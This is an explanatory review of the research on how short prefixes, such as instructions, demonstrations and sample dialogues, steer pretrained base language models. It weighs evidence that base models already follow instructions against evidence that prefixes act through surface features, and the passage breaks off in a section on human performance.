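# Steering pretrained language models with short prefixes: the evidence and the mechanism

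## Base models, prefixes and the question of mechanism

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, until it is good at predicting what comes next in a huge collection of web pages, books, papers and code. In post-training, they train it further to behave as an assistant. A base model is one that has only been pretrained.

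A prefix is material placed before a model's input without changing its weights. A few lines can get a base model to answer a question instead of continuing with more questions. Researchers agree that this happens but disagree about why. This matters in practice because their explanations predict different results when someone translates the prefix, garbles it or asks for something new.

### What a base model does with a request

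A language model predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A sampling program picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Pretraining raises the probability of the token that came next in the corpus. Neither pretraining nor sampling marks one stretch of text as a request and the next as its answer.

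So a request is the beginning of a document. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", which a base model may continue with a request for a cake recipe. Many real pages contain similar series of requests, such as lists of search suggestions, writing exercises and forum threads. OpenAI documented a case in *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the January 2022 post that introduced InstructGPT, a version of the base model GPT-3 further trained on human feedback. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 produced four more requests of the same form, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, attributed this to GPT-3 guessing a pattern as if the text were on a random webpage, according to Axios' *An AI to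 follow instructions* (2022).

The list of requests is a good output by the standard of pretraining. Cleaner data would not necessarily change that. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks deliberately print wrong answers to explain the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern may complete "Answer:" with a wrong option followed by the reason it is wrong.

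### Conditioning and weight change

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output and $\theta$ for the weights. With a prefix in front, the probability of an output is

$$p(y \mid \text{prefix}, x; \theta) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid \text{prefix}, x, y_{<i}; \theta),$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the output and $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it. Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting techniques, give essentially this formula. The prefix appears only to the right of the bar, as one more thing the prediction depends on. The smallest example comes from Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*: put "Barack" in front, and the probability of "Obama" goes up sharply.

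Fine-tuning works on $\theta$ instead. In instruction tuning, the variety most relevant here, developers collect $k$ pairs of instructions and good responses and change the weights so as to reduce

$$-\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p(\text{response}_j \mid \text{instruction}_j; \theta).$$

The result is a new set of weights $\theta'$, and from then on the model computes $p(y \mid x; \theta')$ with no prefix needed.

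Made-up probabilities for three groups of possible continuations illustrate the difference. The input is the tiramisu request, and the prefix is a line stating that a cook answers readers' letters, followed by one letter and its reply.

| Invented numbers | More requests | A tiramisu recipe | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no prefix | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Base model, with prefix | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
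| Fine-tuned model, no prefix | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The base model has the same weights with and without the prefix. The prefix raises the odds of a recipe against more requests from 1:12 to 7:1, a factor of 84. Without it, the probability of a recipe falls back to 0.05, so one sample in twenty would still contain one. Someone who looks only at the most probable continuation would see a sudden switch, though the underlying probabilities may have shifted gradually. Fine-tuning reaches 0.95 by changing the function the model computes, for this request and potentially for every other input.

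Whatever a base model does under a prefix comes from the pretrained weights and the information in the prefix. This limits the possible explanations but doesn't establish which is correct, because weights fitted to a large share of the written web could support many different procedures.

### Kinds of prefix

An instruction describes the wanted behaviour in words, as in "Translate the following into Spanish." A demonstration is a worked example, with an input and its output. Schulhoff and colleagues give the example of "Night: Noche" followed by "Morning:", where one demonstration conveys the task without an instruction. Many prefixes combine the two, while others use neither and imitate a kind of document. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) recounts that, for one reading test, GPT-3's developers tried a prompt that looked like an exam with an answer key, because text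 of that sort probably occurred in pretraining.

Researchers call the resulting change of behaviour in-context learning. The paper that introduced GPT-3 used the term both for prefixes in general and for demonstrations alone. The word "learning" also suggests that the model acquires something new, although the prefix may only specify a task that the training data already covered. Here the term means any change in behaviour that comes from the text the model is given, with no change to its weights.

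Prefixes also differ in what they are made of. A hard prompt consists of real tokens from the vocabulary. A soft prompt consists of vectors, lists of numbers that take the place of a token's numerical form and need not match any token. An optimiser finds these vectors while the model stays frozen. Prompt tuning (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021, *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*) places them at the input layer, while Li and Liang's prefix tuning places them at every layer. Both methods count as conditioning because $\theta$ never changes. Every written instruction is a hard prompt, but automatic search can also find hard prompts that work and that no person can read.

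### How a prefix reaches the output

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called an activation. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the activation at the last position after the last layer.

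Information moves between positions through attention. Each layer contains a number of attention heads, and each head computes three vectors at every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head's output at position $i$ is a weighted average of values,

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j,$$

where the weight $a_{ij}$ is large when the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$, and the weights for each $i$ sum to one. The sum covers position $i$ itself and the positions before it, never later ones. A prefix therefore influences everything to its right, and nothing to its right can influence it. Its positions add new terms to the sum, and since the weights have to total one, whatever the prefix gains the other positions lose.

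*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, describes the process as a cycle in which each layer builds features from the current activations, uses them to select information from elsewhere in the text, and adds the result back. The parameters $\theta$ stay frozen throughout, and only the activations change.

Induction heads, which copy earlier patterns in the text, are a well-studied example of how this can produce behaviour. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and "Harry" has just appeared again, an induction head raises the probability of "Potter". Researchers can test such claims by blocking attention from one position to another, or by inserting an activation from one run of the model into another, and measuring how the output probabilities change.

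### Whether a prefix works, and why

Prefixes were already used to change the behaviour of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, as Schulhoff and colleagues note in their short history of prompting. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked paid raters to compare outputs from InstructGPT and GPT-3 on requests from real users. The raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a few demonstrations before the request. The prefix roughly doubled GPT-3's share of wins, from 15% to 29%, but still left it well behind.

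More recent base models also respond to prefixes, but how well the prefixes work depends on the task. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tried to make four base models from the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 families write about sixty different concepts, such as carrots. Putting a sentence like "You are a chatbot that specializes in carrots" before a generic request worked better than three methods of activation steering, which change the model's activations directly, and produced more fluent text. But prefixes did worse than all three methods at suppressing toxic language.

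A prefix can even bring out behaviour that has little direct precedent in the pretraining data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained models almost entirely on English text from before 1931 (their filter let some later material through) and gave them a few Python functions as demonstrations. The models solved some new problems when given a hundred attempts at each. Every correct solution was either one simple line or a small modification of a demonstration. In one case, the prefix contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

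Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but it might also be near-verbatim copying with one lucky substitution among a hundred attempts. The output alone isn't enough to tell which, because different procedures often yield the same text. The same problem makes it hard in general to answer the second question, why a prefix works.

In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a test in which copying a demonstration and applying definitions give different answers. Each prompt defines word endings for four properties. In their example, "big" adds *-or*, "one" adds *-um* and "many" adds *-nak*. The prompt then demonstrates three of the four possible combinations on invented words, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for the missing combination, "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives *wug-or-nak*,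 while copying the ending of the closest demonstration gives *wug-or-um*. The copied form received at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability in six of the seventeen models, at most 30% in eight, and a share in between in three. Model size did not explain the split, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model copied and a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters applied the definitions. Base models may therefore not all use the same mechanism, even on one narrow task.

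The literature offers three main accounts:

- The instruction account holds that the model follows the prefix as an instruction, using a link between requests and responses that it acquired in pretraining.
- The surface account holds that the model reacts to features of the tokens, such as layout, particular words and repeated patterns, largely regardless of what the prefix means.
- The evidence account holds that the prefix changes which kinds of text are probable sources of the current document, and that the model continues the document accordingly.

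The two explanations overlap somewhat, since the layout of an exam paper is both a surface feature and excellent evidence that an answer key comes next. An experimenter can separate them by changing one thing at a time, for instance by keeping the layout and reversing the meaning. Detailed work on model internals has not yet settled the question. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (November 2026) traces how three base models retrieve the right label from up to twelve demonstrations, but it does not cover instruction following.

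### What would count as following an instruction

Testing the instruction account requires a definition of an instruction that experimental results could fail to meet. As a working definition, a prefix acts as an instruction to the degree that its effect depends on what it means and extends to requests unlike those the model has seen before. If the effect depends on meaning, a paraphrase should preserve it, while a small edit that changes the meaning ("a recipe for tiramisu" to "a history of tiramisu") should change the output to match.

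An output can satisfy an instruction even if the model didn't produce it by following the instruction. An experiment by Chan and colleagues shows a similar problem in tests of logic. They gave thirteen base models 7,600 prompts of the form "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," and 7,600 more in which the second sentence was "Sam made dinner". In the first form it is valid to conclude that Sam made dinner. In the second it is a fallacy to conclude that Ann had lunch. A crude rule produces both conclusions: write the name that has appeared only once, then copy the words that followed it. Most of the models gave the output that this rule predicts on most prompts of both forms. The result shows that a high score on the valid prompts alone is very little evidence of logical inference, though it doesn't prove that the models lack any capacity for inference, since people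 commit the same fallacy.

The novelty requirement also needs a clear criterion, because almost every common word occurs somewhere in a pretraining corpus. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) call an instruction unsupported for a task if pretraining never paired it with that task, however familiar its words. Their example is "revert", which can mean "reply" in Indian English but mostly means "undo" in programming text. The definition above is best tested with new pairings in which ordinary meaning still determines what to do, such as an unusual combination of familiar demands. An arbitrary private label like "Atlas" is a poor test, because a competent human reader could not follow it without examples either.

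Whether a pairing is new to a base model depends on the pretraining corpus, and developers often include instruction data in it. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot rule out that recent base models such as Llama or Mistral were trained on other models' outputs. The Pythia models are safer, because their corpus predates the widespread availability of assistant transcripts. OLMo 2's corpus contains such transcripts, according to *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), which used the two families to study what models write about themselves. It predicted that the transcripts would instil assistant-like behaviour in the OLMo base model, but the measured behaviour stayed flat across four trillion tokens of training. Assistant transcripts in the corpus therefore needn't make a base model act like an assistant, at least on that measure, but they weaken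 any claim that a recent model is following requests of a kind it never saw in training.

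## The view that base models already follow instructions

The web contains many requests followed by answers, such as forum questions, help pages, exam papers with keys, and recipe columns. A model can't predict such text well without learning which answers suit which requests. On the instruction account, pretraining therefore leaves a general mapping from instructions to responses in the weights. A base model given the tiramisu request writes more requests because they are more probable than a recipe, even though it has learned to connect the request with a recipe. A prefix only has to make answering more probable than continuing with requests.

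If this view is right, a short prefix should help a base model with requests unlike anything in the prefix. Base and tuned models should mostly predict the same next words once an answer has begun. A base model should also assign a higher probability to a suitable answer than to an unsuitable one, even when it would almost never produce either.

### Fourteen sample conversations

The idea of using a prefix in place of assistant training goes back to Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, put fourteen invented conversations between a person and an assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before a base model's input. Two of the researchers had written the conversations without much planning, before the team built any of its evaluations. The assistant in them is polite, helpful and accurate,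 but never has to refuse a dangerous request.

The team tried the prefix on seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Their main test had about two hundred items, each with a query, a better response and a worse one, divided among helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a catch-all category. A model passed an item if the query raised the probability of the better response by a larger factor than that of the worse one. The prefix improved the scores, and larger models gained more. Harmlessness scores rose too, even though the conversations in the prefix contain no example of an assistant resisting a harmful request. The instruction account predicts this sort of generalisation, but it could also come from the model picking up a type of character, since polite and accurate people in written text seldom help with crimes.

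The result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that were chosen so that larger models would do worse, was weaker. Training in the effect of the fourteen conversations slightly improved the largest models' scores by the standard measure. An earlier version of the paper scored the task in a non-standard way, which the team corrected. Examples taken from TruthfulQA itself worked much better as a prefix than the general conversations did.

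They also measured toxicity by having the models complete the openings of sentences. Toxicity was lower with the prefix, and for toxic openings the reduction grew with model size. But the models with the prefix also received each opening inside a request for a non-toxic completion, while the plain models received only the opening, so we can't tell how much of the reduction came from the conversations and how much from the request. This hardly matters for the view that base models already follow instructions, since a base model that writes less toxic text because it was asked to is following an instruction.

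The prefix did little harm to the larger models' capabilities. Small models wrote worse Python with it, but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models (in versions with extra training on code) wrote better. Models of every size scored slightly lower with the prefix on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Changing the punctuation and spacing of the passages affected these scores far more than the prefix did.

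Paid raters also compared the models in conversation. The team left out models with no prefix because they probably would not have kept to the dialogue format. Models given a prefix with only one conversation won 44% of comparisons against those given the full fourteen at 13 billion parameters, and 47% at 52 billion, so the other thirteen conversations added fairly little. This result is more likely if the prefix selects a behaviour the model already has than if it must teach the behaviour from scratch.

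### Training the prefix into the weights

A long prefix takes up room in the model's limited input and costs computation every time. Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation to avoid this. The aim is a model that predicts, without the prefix, what the original model predicts with it. Write $C$ for the conversations, $p_0$ for the original model and $X$ for ordinary text. Training then minimises

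$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first and equals zero when they match.

The team ran the 52-billion-parameter model with the prefix on a mixture of pretraining text and questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. At each position, they stored the model's fifty most probable next tokens and their probabilities, then trained models of every size to reproduce those probabilities without the prefix. The smaller models learned from a much larger one, so their scores don't measure the effect of the prefix alone on a small model.

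Fine-tuning a model on the fourteen conversations is different from distilling them. Fine-tuning makes text that resembles the conversations more probable, whereas distillation trains the model to make the predictions it would make with the conversations in front of the input. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model given this list as a prefix predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on the list makes similar lists more probable, but it doesn't make the model predict 64 at the start of a new text.

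On many of the evaluations, the distilled models did about as well as models with the real prefix, and raters preferred the real prefix only about 53% of the time. The advantage over plain fine-tuning shrank a great deal when the team also put two sample conversations before the input. Distillation shows that a change in weights can store much of a prefix's effect and still apply it to new inputs, but it doesn't show whether the original model treated the conversations as instructions.

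### The tokens that tuning changes

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much shorter prefix, called URIAL, of 1,011 tokens. It describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three fixed questions with answers. The questions are about renewable energy, how a detective could get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. Each answer addresses the question, lists points where that suits it, and ends with a short summary. The reply about torture comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests better courses of action. On the team's own tests, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B with this prefix scored slightly above the versions their developers had fine-tuned. Using three other examples barely changed Mistral's score.

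The team designed URIAL after comparing base models with their tuned versions token by token. The tuned model answered a request, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the team gave the base model the request and the tuned model's answer up to that point, then checked how it ranked the tuned model's next token. Over 1,000 requests, that token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. For three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 5% to 8% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three.

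Most of those tokens belong to the style of an assistant. They include "However", "Here", "Thank", "sorry", "cannot" and the beginning of "Remember", which often opens a closing reminder. Words that carry information mostly did not change. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name and most facts about its size were also the base model's first choices. The models differed most at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the tuned model's choice was on average within the base model's top five. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches style, and that the knowledge in the answers comes from pretraining. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated the comparison on reasoning and mathematics and got similar figures for one tuned model, with 78.9% of positions unchanged and 5.5% outside the base model's top three.

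The tuned model had written everything before each position being compared, so the base model never had to begin the answer or keep it on course. In effect, at every position after the first, it was given a prefix containing part of a good answer. The agreement therefore supports the claim that a suitable prefix is enough, but it is only weak evidence of how close the base model is to answering on its own. Any two competent models of English would also agree to some extent, since many words are easy to guess from the ones before them.

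A change to a small share of tokens is not necessarily a small change. Hewitt and colleagues compare this to chess, where a weak engine may choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, yet it could be very hard to work out which of the remaining moves to change, and how.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this for mathematical reasoning in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, solved 10.0% of 120 competition problems. A version trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, solved 19.3%. They then generated text with the base model but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This hybrid solved 18.4%.

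The trained model's answers usually began with "Alright". Making the base model start with that word and then continue on its own gave 13.2%, or about a third of the gain. When Zhang and colleagues kept "Alright" but used the base model's first choices at the positions where the two models differed, the result was 14.7%. So a one-word prefix to the answer brought out some ability the base model already had, but over a third of the gain depended on a few choices that the base model would have made differently.

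Lin's measure may also miss changes, because a token can remain the first choice while its probability rises from 0.4 to 0.9. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared whole probability distributions in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). Reinforcement learning left them nearly identical at more than 83% of positions with one method and more than 98% with another. Supervised fine-tuning, which is used in instruction tuning, changed them at far more positions and throughout the response. The team tested a single 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, so the result doesn't refute Lin and colleagues on ordinary requests, but it suggests that "tuning changes only a few tokens" is too strong as a general claim.

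### Learning to answer without seeing questions

The best evidence for a mapping in the weights comes from Hewitt and colleagues, who removed the mapping from the training data and looked at whether instruction following appeared anyway. One of their tests looks at what base models already prefer. They took pairs of instructions with their proper responses, and counted how often a model gave the first instruction's response a higher probability than the second one's:

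$$p(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction}).$$

Base Llama-2-7B was right 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the same model after instruction tuning and 50% for a model that ignored the instruction. By this measure, tuning did not improve how well the model matched answers to requests.

The test is fairly easy, though. Given a request about tiramisu, a model could correctly rate a text about tiramisu as a more probable continuation than one about tax law from shared words alone. Choosing between a recipe for tiramisu and a history of tiramisu would be a stricter test of whether the model uses the request's meaning.

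Another of their experiments, response tuning, is harder to explain by shared words. They fine-tuned the base model on the responses from LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen instructions and responses, but replaced every instruction with an empty string, so the training data didn't show which instruction each response answered. They then compared the base model and the response-tuned model with a model tuned on the full pairs, using AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model judges two responses to the same request. The base model won 2.4% of its comparisons and the response-tuned model won 43.3%, where 50% would mean equal quality.

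Two other explanations seemed possible. The words "user" and "assistant", which labeled the turns in training, might already suggest answering, but the win rate was still 41.8% when the letters A and B replaced them. Also, 99 of the responses began by restating the question, which gives the model some of the mapping from instructions to responses. The team rewrote those responses and repeated the experiment with a second base model, OLMo-7B-Feb2024. The win rate was 43.3%, almost the same as before the rewriting.

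One way to understand this is to split the probability of a response $y$ to a request $x$ into two factors. Let $R$ stand for "the continuation is the kind of text an assistant would write". Then

$$p(y \mid x) = p(R \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, R).$$

The ranking test compares two responses to the same request, so $p(R \mid x)$ cancels and only the second factor affects the result. Base models do well on this test. Their $p(R \mid x)$ is low, but training on responses alone can raise it, even though that training contains no information about which response goes with which request.

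Fine-tuning also didn't have to teach the right kind of response. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned models on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from their titles, and then gave them ordinary requests. The models mostly answered in ordinary prose. After training on school mathematics problems, for instance, a model would give a sensible answer about the names of US states and then add four hash marks and a number, the way every solution in the training set ended. The exception was models trained on records of chess games, which replied to almost everything with a chess game. The team suggests this may be because the games all start in much the same few ways.

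| Change to the model | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Tuned on responses alone | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Tuned on mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Tuned on poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Tuned on short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Tuned on recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Tuned on chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules | 24.4% | not reported |

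The rules in the last row involve no training. At each step, a short program gives every token in the vocabulary a score $r$, and the new probability is proportional to $p_{\text{base}} \cdot e^{r}$. One rule raises the score of the token that ends the text as the response gets longer. After 100 tokens the score is 6, which multiplies the odds of stopping by about 400. Another subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token already in the response. The third changes the scores of fifteen tokens by fixed amounts. For example, it makes "I" about 150 times less likely, because base models tended to begin needless refusals with it, and slightly raises the scores of list markers and headings. Dropping any one rule reduced the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

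None of the rules takes the content of the request into account, so any connection between the request and the answer must come from the base model. The answers were far from excellent. Hewitt and colleagues call only one of the three they print really good, and a win rate of 24.4% means losing about three comparisons in four. They also adjusted the rules by hand using 56 practice requests. Even so, it is hard to see how the rules could have this effect on a model that could not already answer requests.

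Response tuning and single-task tuning change the model's weights, and the rules change the output probabilities after the model has computed them, so none of these is a prefix. The experiments are evidence that the mapping exists and that a crude change is enough to expose it, but they don't show that a prefix works the same way. A prefix could raise $p(R \mid x)$ by describing an assistant, by showing the layout of a dialogue, or by making a helpful document seem likely, and Hewitt's results are consistent with all three.

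A test of story comprehension also distinguishes having an ability from showing it in an answer. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) compared base OLMo 2 models with their instruction-tuned versions on keeping track of things in a narrative. Instruction tuning improved scores by up to 52.4 percentage points when the models had to answer an open question. When the test measured the same ability without asking a question, tuning didn't help, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%.

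### Instruction data in the pretraining corpus

A serious objection is that if developers put instructions and model answers into the pretraining data, a base model would be expected to link the two, and the experiments would show only that instruction tuning works when it happens early. Hewitt and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out for Llama-2, so they repeated the work on OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers did not intentionally include instruction-tuning data. OLMo ranked the right response higher 74.5% of the time before tuning and 74.3% after, and the table shows that response tuning and most of the narrow tasks affected it much as they did Llama-2. Hewitt and colleagues report results for the three rules only on Llama-2, so the objection still applies to those results.

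"Intentionally" does not rule out accidental exposure, since any large crawl of the web picks up exchanges between people and chatbots. This is less of a concern for the models of Askell and colleagues, which date from 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, and learned from filtered web pages, books, code and smaller sources such as Stack Exchange. Any mapping from requests to responses in those models probably came from people answering other people. This fits a finding in *The Assistant Axis* (2026) that a direction corresponding to the assistant in the activations of tuned models made base models write as helpful human types.

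For recent base models the objection is much stronger. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining, in which they continue pretraining on a smaller, better dataset, and release the result as the base model. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one such dataset in unusually exact terms. The developers kept question-answer pairs and chat data out of the main corpus of 6 trillion tokens. They then midtrained on 100 billion tokens, of which 5.0% came from Flan, a collection of older benchmarks recast as instructions, and 1.1% from the instruction-tuning data of an earlier assistant, Tülu 3. Another 14% was synthetic questions and answers, and about 8% was worked reasoning, much of it written by other models.

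The two instruction sets make up only about one in a thousand training tokens. But the Tülu 3 portion alone contains 1.45 million documents, roughly 1,400 times the number of examples in LIMA, and it comes near the end of training. The developers also replaced the special markers that separate turns in chat data with blank lines, because models trained on the markers printed them in their output and their scores collapsed. The Olmo 3 base model was therefore trained on many documents in which a request is followed by a blank line and an answer. Many researchers would use the same format to test a base model without a prefix.

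Olmo 3 isn't an outlier. Its predecessor, OLMo 2, had 17 billion tokens of Flan in its midtraining pool, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), and the largest mix included Flan twice, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate model midtrained on Olmo 3's mix and close variants of it. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes models trained from scratch entirely on billions of synthetic instructions and answers made from pretraining documents. On tests of free-form answers, these models beat models with standard pretraining on the same number of tokens. It is hard to say in what sense they would be base models.

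Exposure to instructions may also change how easily a base model can be steered. Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, studied seven base models from three families, along with their tuned versions. Gemma 2's developers kept instruction data out of pretraining, while Qwen2.5's developers mixed it in. For each model, Xu computed a direction by averaging the activations on prompts that ask for an explanation by analogy and subtracting the average for prompts that ask for a technical one. Xu then added this direction to the activations while the model answered a neutral prompt. Every base model had such a direction, but adding it did almost nothing in base Gemma 2 models, whereas base Qwen2.5 models began to use more analogies. The direction was also nearly the same before and after tuning in Qwen2.5 (cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 means identical) and quite different in Gemma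 2 (0.37 to 0.66).

This is a problem for a strong version of the instruction account, because Gemma 2 had the representation, but simply adding a vector was not enough to make it affect behaviour. However, Xu added vectors rather than prefixes, and the model families differ in much more than their instruction data. A cleaner test would train the same model with and without that data. Olmo 3's developers did this for instructions and worked reasoning together, and including the data raised the average benchmark score from 48.8 to 50.7, with the largest gain in mathematics. Those benchmarks cover multiple-choice questions, short answers, mathematics and code, so they don't show how much the same data changes a base model's response to an ordinary request.

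## The view that prefixes work through surface features

According to the surface account, most of a prefix's effect comes from surface features: the layout, the words that serve as answers, and strings the model can copy. For example, the fourteen conversations that Askell and colleagues used show a helpful assistant, but they also repeat a layout in which a person writes and an assistant replies. A base model could continue that layout without using anything the conversations convey about being helpful.

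If this view is right, replacing an instruction with nonsense, or with an instruction for another task, should do little harm as long as the surface stays similar. Replacing an answer word with a synonym should do a lot of harm, even though the meaning barely changes. Experiments support both predictions surprisingly well, but many of them used fine-tuned models, so their implications for a frozen base model are less clear.

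### Instructions for the wrong task

Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. They wrote about thirty templates, most of which put some text between or around the two sentences. Instructive templates describe the task, moderately misleading ones describe a related task, such as spotting a paraphrase, and extremely misleading ones describe an unrelated task. Irrelevant templates add a stray remark, and null templates add nothing. They counted a prediction as correct if the model gave the right answer, "yes" or "no", a higher probability than the wrong one.

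The table gives the median accuracy of three large models with sixteen solved examples. T0 is a version of T5 that its developers had already instruction-tuned on hundreds of prompts.

| Template | Example of the added text | GPT-3 (175B), frozen | T5 (11B), fine-tuned | T0 (11B), fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that…?" | 65.3% | 66.8% | 79.4% |
| Irrelevant | "Single-family zoning is bad for American cities." | 61.0% | 64.3% | 79.1% |
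| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as…?" | 65.0% | 59.6% | 79.4% |
| Extremely misleading | "Is the sentiment positive?" | 61.7% | 59.9% | 74.0% |
| Null | none | below 50% | 55.6% | 69.9% |

For T0, a remark about zoning worked as well as a proper instruction. In most of the fine-tuned models, at least one kind of misleading template did clearly worse than the instructive ones, but the kind varied from model to model. Null templates did worst for all three models in the table.

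Webson and Pavlick used the solved examples in two ways. In one, they fine-tuned T5, T0 and the smaller model ALBERT on the examples, with the template attached to each one. Fine-tuning changed the models' weights, so the models could learn the task from the answers regardless of the template. They learned about equally fast with good and irrelevant templates, but this is little evidence about how a prefix affects a model whose weights stay fixed.

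GPT-3 is the only base model in the study that stayed frozen. It received the sixteen examples as demonstrations in its prefix. Instructive templates scored 4.3 points higher than irrelevant ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment was small because the cost of OpenAI's service limited Webson and Pavlick to one run per template. They acknowledge that the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove there is no difference, so the instruction may have had a modest effect or none.

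The demonstrations also limit how much any instruction could matter, because sixteen answered pairs already show what the task is. Without them, GPT-3 did barely better than chance with nearly every template, including the instructive ones, so the study has no case of a frozen base model doing the task well from an instruction alone.

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, found this swamping effect directly, though in four models that had mostly had further training. The tasks were synthetic, such as checking whether a path through a maze is valid. With few demonstrations, replacing the instruction with random words lowered accuracy a great deal, at some points to zero. With 50 to 100 demonstrations, the random words nearly matched the real description. An instruction is one piece of information, and each demonstration adds another, so the instruction's share shrinks as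 the demonstrations accumulate. This would happen even in a model that understood instructions perfectly well.

Webson and Pavlick also tested the T0 models with no examples and no further fine-tuning, which is closer to ordinary prompting, although the models had already been instruction-tuned. The most broadly trained version, T0++, was the only model in the study whose accuracy differed significantly between instructive templates and every other category. Even so, it scored 78% when prompted to say whether the text was grammatical, the same as with one of the proper instructions. The sentences in the dataset are all grammatical, so a model that followed this prompt would always answer "yes" and score 52.7%.

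### The words that serve as answers

Changing the answer words had a much larger effect than changing the template. When Webson and Pavlick fine-tuned ALBERT on 32 examples, median accuracy fell by 22.2 points if the model had to answer "no" for an implied hypothesis and "yes" otherwise. This drop is expected if the model is sensitive to the meaning of "yes" and "no". But models also learned far more slowly with "agree" and "disagree", or "good" and "bad", which a person would find almost as natural as "yes" and "no". T0 did better when it answered "yes" or "no" to a question about whether the paragraph starts with "the" than when it answered "cat" or "dog" to a proper instruction.

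The irrelevant templates, like the instructive ones, put the hypothesis in quotation marks and ended with a question mark. Removing these marks made ALBERT and T0 perform substantially worse with irrelevant templates but not with instructive ones. The zoning remark therefore succeeded partly because the text around it still looked like a question.

Later work has found similar sensitivity in instruction-tuned models. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) reports that changing only the format of the answer labels moved LLaMA-70B's accuracy by up to 72.2 points.

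A large effect from a single word may come from the word's meaning rather than its surface form. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.5 adopted a supplied piece of context 95.6% of the time under the heading "Instruction:" and 11.4% of the time under "Example:". The headings differ in meaning as well as spelling, and a careful reader would also be more likely to adopt context labeled as an instruction. When the "Instruction:" label appeared inside an "Example:" label, adoption was only 5.8%. This should not have happened if the token "Instruction" triggered adoption wherever it occurred.

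### What people do with the same templates

Webson and Pavlick assumed that a person who understands instructions would do badly with irrelevant ones. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption by giving lightly edited versions of the templates to people recruited online. Each participant first saw one test item, with no examples and no feedback, and had to answer "yes" or "no".

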